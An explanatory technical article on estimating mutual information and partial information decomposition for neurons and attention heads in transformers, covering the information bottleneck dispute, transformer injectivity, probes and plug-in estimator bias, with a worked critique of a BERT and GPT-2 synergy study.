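# Mutual information and partial information decomposition for neurons and attention heads: how to estimate them and what they show

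## What is being measured, and in which parts of a language model

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory and has become a standard tool for measuring dependence without assuming its form. Partial information decomposition (PID), a later extension to several variables and one target, splits the information that the variables carry about the target into a redundant part, available from each of them, unique parts, available from only one, and a synergistic part, available only from the combination. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) lists neural codes, environmental variables, machine-learning features and questionnaire items among the things researchers have applied PID to.

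Language models are a newer subject than brains, and easier to study in one respect. Neuroscientists record from a small sample of cells, while anyone with a model's weights can record every internal value on any input and rerun the model with any of those values changed. Researchers who measure information inside these models mostly hope to find where a computation happens, so this section describes the model's parts first.

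### The parts of a transformer

The language models in question are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and output a probability for every token that could come next. At each position in the sequence, the model keeps one vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as a learned vector for the token at that position, and every later component adds its output to it.

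The components come in layers, of which GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons. A head's output at position i is a vector, and in a lightly simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, it is

head output at i = Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all positions j up to and including i.

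Here xⱼ is the residual vector at position j as the layer receives it, W is a learned matrix specific to the head, and aᵢⱼ is the share of the head's attention on position j. The head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

An MLP neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual vector and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, which scales a fixed output vector that is added back to the stream. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector by one more matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit.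 The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

From here on, a unit means any part of the model that someone might measure, whether a neuron, a head or a layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate its axes, and every matrix that connects to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single coordinate of the residual stream is therefore an arbitrary direction. Individual neurons are real parts of the model because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so rotating their axes would change the model's behaviour.

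Ablation is one of two common procedures for interfering with a unit. It replaces the unit's output with a stand-in, such as zeros, the unit's average output or its output on another input, and lets the rest of the computation run. The resulting change in the logits, or in the model's score on a task, measures how much the behaviour depended on the unit.

Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, copies a unit's activity from the first run into the second, and continues the second run from there. If the second output moves towards the first, the copied activity influences the answer. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which copying an MLP output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

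The results of both procedures depend on how they are carried out. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing values with zeros can push a model into states it never enters on real text. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the input could lead to disparate conclusions about the same model.

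### Entropy and mutual information

Take a variable X with finitely many values x, each with probability p(x). Its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X, averaged over the values of X. Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

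I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Suppose half the sentences in a dataset are in the past tense, and a neuron is on for 90% of those sentences and off for 90% of the rest. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the tense before looking at the neuron and 0.469 bits afterwards, so the MI is 0.531 bits.

MI is symmetric and never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Correlation, by contrast, can be zero even when the variables are dependent. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X squared, their correlation is zero, but their MI is 0.918 bits, which is the full entropy of Y.

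With a third variable in play, conditional mutual information measures what X adds about Y for someone who already knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

The information that X₁ and X₂ together carry about Y is I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁), which is the information X₁ provides plus what X₂ adds when X₁ is already known.

Two properties of MI matter throughout. First, processing X cannot increase its MI with Y, so I(g(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function g (the data processing inequality). Second, invertible relabelling leaves MI unchanged, so the two sides are equal if g is one-to-one. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) states both as theorems.

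In a transformer, the inequality applies to the residual vectors at all positions in a layer taken together. Later layers compute only from these vectors, so the full set at a later layer cannot hold more information about any property of the text than the full set at an earlier one. The vector at a single position can gain information from layer to layer, because attention heads bring it in from other positions. MI at the last token can therefore rise through the layers without violating the inequality.

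MI is invariant under relabelling, which is desirable in a measure of dependence but also means that MI ignores the format of a variable's values. For example, multiplying a neuron's activation by 1,000 leaves its MI with every other variable unchanged, but the next layer would produce quite different output if it received the scaled activation.

### Two copies and an exclusive-or

Two small examples show what happens when there are two sources X₁ and X₂ and one target Y.

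In one example, Y is a fair coin flip and both sources are exact copies of it. Either source alone determines Y, so it provides 1 bit of information. Both together also provide 1 bit, since Y has only 1 bit of uncertainty. This is pure redundancy, because both sources provide the same information.

In the other, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X₁ alone gives 0 bits about Y, because X₂ could still be either value, and the same is true of X₂ alone. Together they determine Y exactly, so they give 1 bit. This is pure synergy, and *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) calls it the canonical example. Ranking units by their individual MI with Y would put both sources at the bottom.

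The obvious way to tell the two cases apart is to add up what the sources provide separately and subtract what they provide together. The result is the co-information:

C = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) − I(X₁;Y|X₂).

It is +1 bit for the copies and −1 bit for the exclusive-or. A positive value indicates more redundancy than synergy, a negative value more synergy than redundancy. (Some of the literature uses the name interaction information for the same quantity, often with the sign flipped.)

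Co-information measures only the difference between redundancy and synergy, so it can be zero when both are present. For example, suppose two sources each have two bits, one a copy of a shared coin flip and the other a private coin flip. If the target consists of the shared bit and the exclusive-or of the two private bits, the sources have 1 bit of redundancy about the shared bit and 1 bit of synergy about the exclusive-or, which cancel.

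| Information about Y, in bits | Two copies | Exclusive-or | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| From X₁ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From X₂ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From both together | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Added by X₁ for someone who knows X₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Co-information | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Co-information is redundancy minus synergy, so a value of zero can mean large, equal amounts of both or none of either. PID measures the two separately, but its results depend on the definition used. For example, the output Y of an AND gate is 1 only if both of two fair input bits are 1. Each input gives 0.311 bits of information about Y, the pair gives 0.811, and the co-information is −0.189. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports that PID finds both redundancy and synergy here, whereas co-information shows only synergy. Van Santen and colleagues report that some accepted definitions of PID give the AND gate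 0.311 bits of redundancy while at least one gives it none, and that the three MI values cannot determine which is right.

If two heads hold copies of the same bit, deleting one loses no information. If they hold the two halves of an exclusive-or, deleting either loses all of it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) turns this into a general principle that redundancy is robust and synergy is fragile. For these two examples, the principle correctly describes what an ideal observer could still work out after a deletion, but it may not predict the damage to the model. The model may use only one of the two copies, in which case deleting that one could change its output even though the other remains.

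### Does information show computation?

Riedl and Rosas go further and propose synergy as the test for emergence in AI systems, including in attention heads. Under their proposal, behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This raises a question that applies to all the work described here, which is whether a unit's high MI with some variable, or high synergy in a group of units, shows that the model computes something there.

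Two heads can have synergy about a target even if no part of the model ever combines their information. If their outputs contain independent fair bits, one in each, and a researcher defines the target as the exclusive-or of those bits, the synergy is always 1 bit because the researcher's choice of target combines them.

Using the model's own output as the target only partly helps. The output might depend on that exclusive-or even if the two heads under study play no part in computing it, because neurons elsewhere could compute it from other copies of the same two bits. MI and synergy are functions of a joint probability distribution, and many different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. Van Santen and colleagues put claims about mechanism, such as the claim that two sources act jointly on a target, in a separate class because such claims require assumptions from outside the distribution.

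So it pays to be fussy about wording. "This head encodes the tense of the verb" can mean any of three things.

Saying that a head carries information about tense can mean that the mutual information between the head's output and the tense is above zero. This condition is easy to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that almost everything correlates with everything else in some way. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate. The presence of information is also weak evidence of where a computation happens. If the text determines the tense, all the information about tense is already present in the input to the first layer.

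A stronger claim is that someone can decode the information, and then it matters who is decoding. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. These have high MI with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, and they are useless to anyone without it. Their remedy is to fix a family V of permitted predictors and replace each entropy with the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can reach. The difference between the two,

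I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

is the usable information. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary MI. If V contains only logistic regressions, the two bits of an exclusive-or have zero usable information about the result, because the best such predictor ignores its inputs and says 50%. Ordinary MI gives 1 bit. Usable information also escapes the data processing inequality: decrypting a message increases it. That fits a common picture of what the layers of a network do, which is to rearrange information that was there from the start into a form that simple operations can handle.

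Researchers test decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a unit's activity. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that one can view training a probe as estimating MI.

The third claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its behaviour depends on the unit because of what the unit carries about tense. Measurements of recorded activity cannot establish this, so it has to be tested with a suitable intervention. Damage after ablation shows that the unit matters, but not that tense is the reason. For example, a unit that gives the same output on every input has zero entropy, and so zero MI with everything, yet setting it to zero could badly degrade the model's performance if later layers depend on that constant. Patching the unit's activation between inputs that differ only in tense comes closer to showing that tense is the reason.

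Information must be present for a probe to decode it or for the model to use it, but being decodable and being used do not imply each other. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a vision transformer trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes on the image patches that contain objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but activation patching at those positions did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same probes did poorly, but patching changed the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar result in the language model Gemma-2-9B. Of the 100 internal features most closely aligned with a probe for truth, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive.

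## Choosing the variables: what varies, what stands for a unit, and what the target is

A trained language model produces the same activations and logits every time it runs on the same text, so the variation needed to measure mutual information has to come from outside the weights. It usually comes from the prompts, which researchers draw from a dataset. It can also come from token position, if researchers pool many positions from each text, or from sampling, if the model generates text by drawing each token at random from its output probabilities. Researchers can also add noise to the activations.

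An MI value therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model. The neuron from the previous section that matches the tense 90% of the time has 0.531 bits of MI with tense when half the sentences are in the past tense. When only one sentence in ten is in the past tense, the same neuron has 0.211 bits, because there is less uncertainty about tense to remove.

Pooling positions can create MI that doesn't exist at any single position. Suppose two neurons are both on throughout the first half of every prompt and off throughout the second half. At any fixed position both are constant, so their MI is zero. When all positions are pooled, their MI is 1 bit, all of it due to position. Measuring MI at each position separately and then averaging removes this effect.

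### Why exact MI cannot tell layers apart

Write X for the input and T for the activity of a hidden layer. In a deterministic network T is a function of X, so nothing about T remains uncertain once X is known. If X has finitely many values, then H(T|X) = 0 and

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T).

If different inputs always produce different activity, H(T) equals H(X). With 4,096 equally likely inputs, every such layer has exactly 12 bits of MI with the input, whatever its weights are, trained or untrained.

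When the input X and the activity are both continuous, their MI is generally infinite, because X determines the activity exactly and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many binary digits.

Neither case needs a wide layer. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that a deterministic network can store information about X in arbitrarily fine variations of T, even when deeper layers have fewer neurons. They note that with nonlinear functions that always increase, such as tanh, distinct inputs stay distinct for all but a "measure-zero" set of weights, meaning a set that a random draw has no chance of landing in.

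### The information bottleneck dispute

This problem was at the centre of a dispute about much simpler networks than language models. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed to analyse networks with the information bottleneck, an existing theory of optimal summaries. A good summary T of an input X keeps what matters for a label Y and drops the rest, so the theory minimises

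I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets how much the label information is worth. Each layer then becomes a point in the "information plane", with its MI with the input on one axis and its MI with the label on the other.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked those points during training. They used small tanh networks that sorted 4,096 binary patterns into two classes. To calculate MI, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins and treated the bin numbers as the layer's activity. Over 50 random initialisations, they saw two phases. The layers gained information about the label for a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input for thousands more. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small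 random batches of data, and believed the compression largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.

The exact MI of a tanh layer with those 4,096 patterns is 12 bits throughout training, so the measured fall must have come from the binning. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) explains how binning produced it. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the original result, but the compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

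A model with a single hidden neuron explains the difference. The neuron multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight and applies tanh. While the weight is small, increasing it spreads the outputs over more bins and the binned MI rises. Once the weight is large, nearly every output falls in one of the two end bins, near −1 or 1, and the MI drops towards 1 bit. Weights typically grow during training, which is enough to make the binned MI rise and then fall. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows.

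Saxe and colleagues also changed only the bins. When they spaced the bin edges evenly over the neuron's input, before tanh, most layers no longer compressed. When they used the full precision of the computer's numbers, MI in most layers stayed at 12 bits.

Experiments also gave evidence against the causal claims. Training on the full dataset at every step removes the randomness that was supposed to drive compression, but tanh networks trained this way still compressed. Some networks compressed but overfitted, and others generalised well without compressing.

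Goldfeld and colleagues then argued that the binned measurements had been tracking clustering. In a deterministic network, the binned MI equals the entropy of the bin numbers, which is high when the activity vectors spread over many bins and low when they gather in a few. During training, the activity vectors for inputs from the same class tended to cluster together. On this reading, the 2017 plots showed real clustering in the networks that had been mislabeled as mutual information.

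Goldfeld and colleagues made it possible for MI to change by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron's output during both training and use. An image classifier made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. In a noisy version of the original tanh network, MI with the input rose and then fell as the clusters tightened. Constraining the weights prevented tight clusters and removed this compression, and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%.

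Goldfeld and colleagues credit earlier work with noticing that MI is infinite or constant in deterministic networks, including Amjad and Geiger's *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018). This affects training as well as measurement. Changing the weights cannot improve an MI term that is infinite or constant, so the term gives gradient descent no useful gradient.

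Later work with noisy layers has not confirmed the simple two-phase picture of fitting followed by compression. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reports no clear large-scale compression phase and says that the number of fitting and compression phases seems to vary from layer to layer.

Noise or binning makes MI finite, but if it exists only in the analysis and not in the network, both properties from the previous section can fail. Saxe and colleagues give an example with two linear neurons in sequence. Dividing the first weight by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it can change the MI. Suppose the input is Gaussian with variance 1, the first weight is 1, and the analyst adds noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the hidden value. The MI is then ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01) = 3.33 bits before the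 rescaling and 0.5 bits after it. The data processing inequality can also fail, because the noise the analyst adds to one layer never reaches the next, so a later layer can appear to have more information about the input than an earlier one.

### Language models keep the whole prompt

Standard transformer language models have the same problem, even though attention averages over many tokens and normalisation discards the scale of a vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that these models are injective, meaning one-to-one. With probability one, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last token.

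The proof has three steps.

1. Fix two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts, for instance by making a head attend to the first token at which they differ. Randomly drawn initial weights therefore separate them with probability one.
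3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region with positive volume into a set of measure zero. Training therefore almost surely never reaches weights at which the two prompts collide.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, finitely many training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth activation functions. ReLU is not smooth, but all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use activation functions that are. Someone can still create collisions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings so that swapping one for the other changes nothing.

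A proof about exact real numbers may not hold on a computer, which rounds them, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They ran 100,000 prompts through several models and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors at each layer they examined. No pair was closer than their collision threshold of one millionth. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, a thousand times the threshold. They also took the 10 prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions in this test, or when they rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits.

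They also recovered prompts from hidden activity. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the model reproduces the recorded vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 20-token prompts without error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position in a layer. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

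*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, since their components map many possible vectors to the same output. This is compatible with the model being one-to-one on the vectors that come from actual token sequences, which are a tiny subset of all possible vectors.

With exact values, layer-wise MI can be the same at every layer. A uniform choice among 100,000 distinct prompts has an entropy of 16.6 bits. If the prompts' last-token vectors are all distinct at each layer, every layer has 16.6 bits of MI with the prompt. Each vector then also identifies any label that the prompt determines, such as the tense of its main verb, so the MI with that label equals the label's full entropy. Any rise in MI at the last token as attention brings in earlier tokens is therefore complete after the first layer.

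The theorem holds even for random initial weights, so an untrained model would give the same flat line. If a published plot shows MI between the full vector and such a label changing from layer to layer, the change must come from the noise, the bins, the summary or the estimator. The change may still be informative, but it doesn't mean that the full vectors at different layers carry different amounts of information about the label.

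The theorem concerns whole vectors, but something similar holds for single neurons. Two prompts rarely give a neuron exactly the same real-valued activation, so at high precision one neuron's activation can come close to identifying which of thousands of prompts the model received. A number stored in 16 bits can carry at most 16 bits of information, but that is still far more than the 1 bit needed for tense. MI also treats a difference of 0.001 between activations the same as a difference of 10, even if the smaller one barely affects the rest of the model.

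### What stands for a head

The obvious summary of a neuron is its activation, rounded or not. An attention head can be summarized in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

The full output vector is the most complete description of what the head adds to the residual stream, but it is the hardest to use because it has many dimensions and, at full precision, usually differs for every prompt. A simpler option is the vector's L2 norm (its length), which *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) uses to measure synergy between heads. One could also record the position the head attends to most, or take the output's dot product with a chosen direction v.

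Suppose a head outputs the vector v when the verb is in the past tense and −v when it is in the present tense, with both equally likely. The output vector carries 1 bit about tense, but its norm carries 0 bits because v and −v have the same length. A neuron in the next layer could distinguish the tenses simply by taking the output's dot product with v, which is positive for past tense and negative for present tense.

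The table compares the four summaries across different ways a uniformly random bit can control the head's behaviour. In the first three rows, the head always attends to the same position.

| What the bit changes | Full vector | Norm | Projection on v | Most-attended position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is v or −v | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output is v or zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output is u or −u, with u perpendicular to v | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
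| Head attends to one of two positions with identical contents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The norm and the projection are functions of the output vector, so by the data processing inequality they cannot carry more information than it does. If the norm has 0.3 bits of MI with tense, the vector has at least 0.3, but the vector may carry all the information about tense even when the norm carries none. This bound does not apply to the most-attended position, which describes where the head's input came from. The last row shows that it can carry a bit that never reaches the output.

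Projecting onto a direction v makes sense when there is a reason to care about that direction. For example, v can come from the weights of a later neuron, or it can be the direction that raises the logit of one answer relative to another. Searching for the v with the highest MI and estimating that MI on the same data inflates the result, so the search and the estimate need separate data.

Summaries cause more trouble for PID, because discarding part of each source can change the kind of information as well as the amount. Let Y be a fair bit and R an independent fair bit, and suppose two heads each output a vector whose length is 1 or 2 and whose sign is positive or negative:

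- Head 1 has length 2 if Y and R differ and length 1 if they match. Its sign gives R.
- Head 2 has length 2 if R is 1 and length 1 if R is 0. Its sign gives Y.

Either full vector determines Y, so the heads are purely redundant. If we replace each vector with its norm, the first norm gives the exclusive-or of Y and R and the second gives R, so the norms are purely synergistic. A finding of pure synergy between norms therefore may not hold for the full vectors.

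### What the target is

The target fixes the question.

| Target | Question that the MI answers |
|---|---|
| A label, such as tense | How much does the unit's activity reveal about this property of the text? |
| The next token | How much does it reveal about what comes next? |
| A logit difference | How closely does it track the model's preference between two answers? |
| Another unit | How far do the two units vary together? |
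| The same unit at a later token | How predictable is the unit from its own past? |

When the target is a label the researcher supplies, a unit can have MI with it by responding to something else that correlates with it in the dataset. If the past-tense sentences are longer, for example, a neuron that responds only to length will have MI with tense. Balancing sentence length across tenses removes this MI, or one can measure I(unit; tense | length) instead.

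Choosing only part of the input as the target can also reveal changes that would be missed by measuring information about the whole input. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 mattered for the task and 70 were noise. The hidden layer's total information about the input did not fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell.

"The next token" can mean the token that follows in a real text, in which case the measurement partly reflects the language and not just the model. It can also mean the model's top prediction, which the prompt determines, or a token sampled from the model's probabilities, which adds randomness that no unit in the model can predict. For example, if the model gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each after every prompt, the sampled token has 1 bit of entropy and zero MI with every activation that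 precedes it.

A logit difference, such as the logit of "was" minus the logit of "were", is closer to a single decision. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so anything that raises or lowers both logits equally cancels out. It is therefore a good target for studying the choice between the two words, but not for studying whether the model assigns either one a high probability. It is also a continuous-valued function of the prompt, so the problem of infinite or saturated MI returns unless the analyst limits its precision.

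When the target is another unit, high MI does not show that the two units communicate. Two heads in the same layer cannot affect each other within that layer, but they can have high MI because both respond to the same word. Between layers, high MI could come from either a common input or a direct connection.

Using a unit's own future as the target raises a similar problem. If an MLP neuron is on for French text and off for English, and the dataset has equal amounts of each with no mixing within a document, then the neuron's activation at one token gives 1 bit about its activation at the next. This is because the language stays the same throughout the document. The result can be mistaken for memory, but the neuron stores nothing from one token to the next, and the model computes its activation afresh each time.

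### Limiting the decoder

Exact MI saturates because it counts every difference between activity vectors that an ideal observer could use, however small or tangled. Usable information counts only what predictors in a fixed family V can use, so it can still compare layers that both contain a label but differ in how easily it can be extracted.

Training a probe on one set of prompts and measuring its average surprise on another gives a practical estimate of usable information. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. For a label evenly split between two values, an average surprise of 0.3 bits means about 0.7 bits of usable information. The separate test set is essential because even a linear probe can usually fit randomly assigned labels when the vector has more dimensions than there are training examples.

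Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when probes fail on a language model's hidden states, the information is still there. Under this approach, the failure could come from too little training data or from a format that the family V cannot handle.

The answer depends on V, and changing V can reverse a comparison. Suppose two layers store the same bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Layer A stores it as the sign of a number, but the sign is wrong 10% of the time. Layer B stores it without error as the magnitude of a number, 1 for one value and 2 for the other, with a random sign. A logistic regression on the number gets 0.531 bits from layer A and none from layer B, because B's positive and negative cases cancel. If the regression also takes the square of the number as an input, it still gets 0.531 bits from A, but it gets the full 1 bit from B.

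There is no general rule for choosing a probe family. The usual argument for linear probes is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so a linear probe roughly matches what that neuron can respond to. But the many layers after an early layer can together compute far more than a weighted sum, so linear probes probably understate what the model can extract from early layers. Bins and added noise also restrict the observer, through a bin width or noise level that depends on the scale of the activations. Choosing a probe family at least defines the restriction by what the observer can compute. If a linear probe for tense first succeeds at layer 12, tense becomes linearly readable there, although the information was already present at layer 1.

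## Estimating from counts, neighbour distances and Gaussian fits

The formulas for MI require true probabilities, but a researcher has only N recorded samples, often one per prompt. This section describes three estimators that do not require training a network. Counting and Gaussian fits can give large MI estimates for independent variables when N is small. Neighbour-distance estimates work well for independent variables but are far too low when dependence is strong. Values below are mostly in nats because the error formulas are simpler in that unit.

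### Counting

The plug-in estimator treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. For two neurons, it works as follows.

1. Divide each neuron's range of activations into bins, and replace each activation with its bin number.
2. Make a table with the first neuron's bins as rows and the second's as columns, and count the samples in each cell. Dividing the counts by N gives the frequencies p̂(i,j), and the row and column totals give p̂(i) and p̂(j).
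3. Compute Î = Σ p̂(i,j) ln [p̂(i,j) / (p̂(i) p̂(j))].

Binning discards detail, which lowers the MI estimate, while having few samples raises it. Finer bins reduce the first error and increase the second.

The second error comes from the entropies. If someone tosses a fair coin twice, both tosses land the same way half the time, and the plug-in entropy is then zero. Its average is 0.5 bits, when the true entropy is 1 bit. For a variable with K possible values, *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives a leading bias of −(K−1)/(2N) nats. MI adds the two separate entropies and subtracts the joint entropy. The joint entropy has the largest downward bias because the table has Kx × Ky cells, so the result is too high:

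bias ≈ −(Kx−1)/(2N) − (Ky−1)/(2N) + (KxKy−1)/(2N) = (Kx−1)(Ky−1)/(2N).

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, proves this formula and confirms it in simulations of independent variables.

For two independent neurons with 32 bins each and 1,000 samples, the formula gives 31 × 31 / 2,000 = 0.48 nats, although the true MI is zero. The neuron from earlier sections that matches tense 90% of the time has 0.37 nats of MI with tense, so the two unrelated neurons would look more closely related than that neuron and tense.

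The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the bias formula from the estimate. In this example it removes most of the error but not all, because the formula is only the leading term of a series and there are just 1,000 samples for 1,024 cells. If all cells are equally likely, direct calculation puts the average plug-in value at about 0.55 nats, so about 0.07 nats rem
ain after the correction. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) cites Paninski's result that the worst-case error in estimating entropy never goes to zero if N grows only in proportion to the number of cells, with or without the correction. Samples therefore have to far outnumber cells, and reducing the bias in this example to 0.01 nats without a correction would take about 48,000 samples.

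MI with a label is much easier to estimate. With 32 bins for the neuron, two values for tense and 1,000 samples, the bias is 31/2,000, or about 0.016 nats. That can still be a problem when the true MI is small. In Bâ's motor insurance example, with three age classes and four classes of claim severity, the true MI is 0.0097 nats. With 100 samples, the bias is about three times the true MI.

Bâ also connects the bias to a standard test of independence. If the variables are independent and N is large, 2N × Î approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (Kx−1)(Ky−1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, which gives the bias formula again. For an on-off neuron and an independent two-valued label, the plug-in MI from 1,000 samples exceeds 0.0019 nats about 5% of the time. Correcting the estimate for bias doesn't change the outcome of the test,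 because the threshold shifts by the same amount.

All these formulas require independent samples. A thousand tokens from ten documents are not independent, because tokens in the same document resemble each other, so the bias can be much larger than the formulas give for N = 1,000.

### Saturation at ln N

N samples can contain at most N different symbols, so a plug-in entropy is at most ln N. The plug-in MI is at most the smaller of the two plug-in entropies. If every sample has a different X symbol, as with the exact activity vectors in the previous section, that symbol identifies the value of Y, and the plug-in MI equals the plug-in entropy of Y. If every sample also has a different Y symbol, the plug-in MI is exactly ln N. Shuffling the Y values among the samples would destroy any real dependence but leave the estimate unchanged.

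Dividing each coordinate of a 64-dimensional head output into 8 bins gives 8⁶⁴ cells, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, so nearly every sample will be alone in its cell.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tests the usual corrections in this situation. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, each with its own pattern of active neurons. The study used each input's region as its symbol and estimated the MI between the region and the class label. It grouped 138 measurements by the ratio of occupied regions to samples, which is near 1 when almost every sample has its own symbol.

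| Average estimate, in bits | Ratio below 0.05 | Ratio above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.439 | 2.941 |
| Miller–Madow | 1.325 | −2.462 |
| Grassberger | 1.410 | 2.935 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.407 | 2.888 |
| Chao–Wang–Jost | 1.407 | 2.876 |

In the right-hand column, the plug-in average is within 0.004 bits of the label's entropy, the maximum possible MI. Miller–Madow gives a negative estimate, which is obviously wrong because MI is never negative. The other three corrections leave the estimate close to the maximum, where it looks like a strong result. They correct each entropy separately, and when almost every sample is alone in its region, the corrections to the region entropy and the joint entropy nearly cancel.

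Repeating the experiment doesn't expose the problem either, because the estimate was most stable where it was least informative. Across five random seeds, the plug-in values had a standard deviation of 0.148 bits when the ratio was below 0.05 and 0.002 bits when it was above 0.9. Any study that uses plug-in estimates should report the number of distinct symbols divided by N, which takes almost no effort to compute.

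### A worked case: attention heads in BERT and GPT-2

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) measures dependence between heads in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama, using 500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. It treats heads as players in a cooperative game and gives each group of heads a value based on the joint entropy of their symbols. A group's "Harsanyi dividend" is the part of its value that its smaller subgroups do not account for. This dividend equals the MI for two heads and, up to a sign, the co-information for three.

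In BERT's first layer, nearly all pairs of heads had an MI of about 6.215, with small variations such as 6.204. Bouchaffra interprets this as high redundancy among the heads. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, which is what a plug-in estimate from 500 examples gives whenever every example has its own symbol in both heads. Two independent lists of 500 different random numbers would give the same value.

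The value of 6.204 fits the same explanation. If four pairs of examples share a symbol in one head, the plug-in entropy of that head falls by 4 × (2/500) × ln 2 = 0.011 nats. Its MI with any head that gives every example a different symbol falls by the same amount, to 6.204. Bouchaffra attributes the variation to sampling noise.

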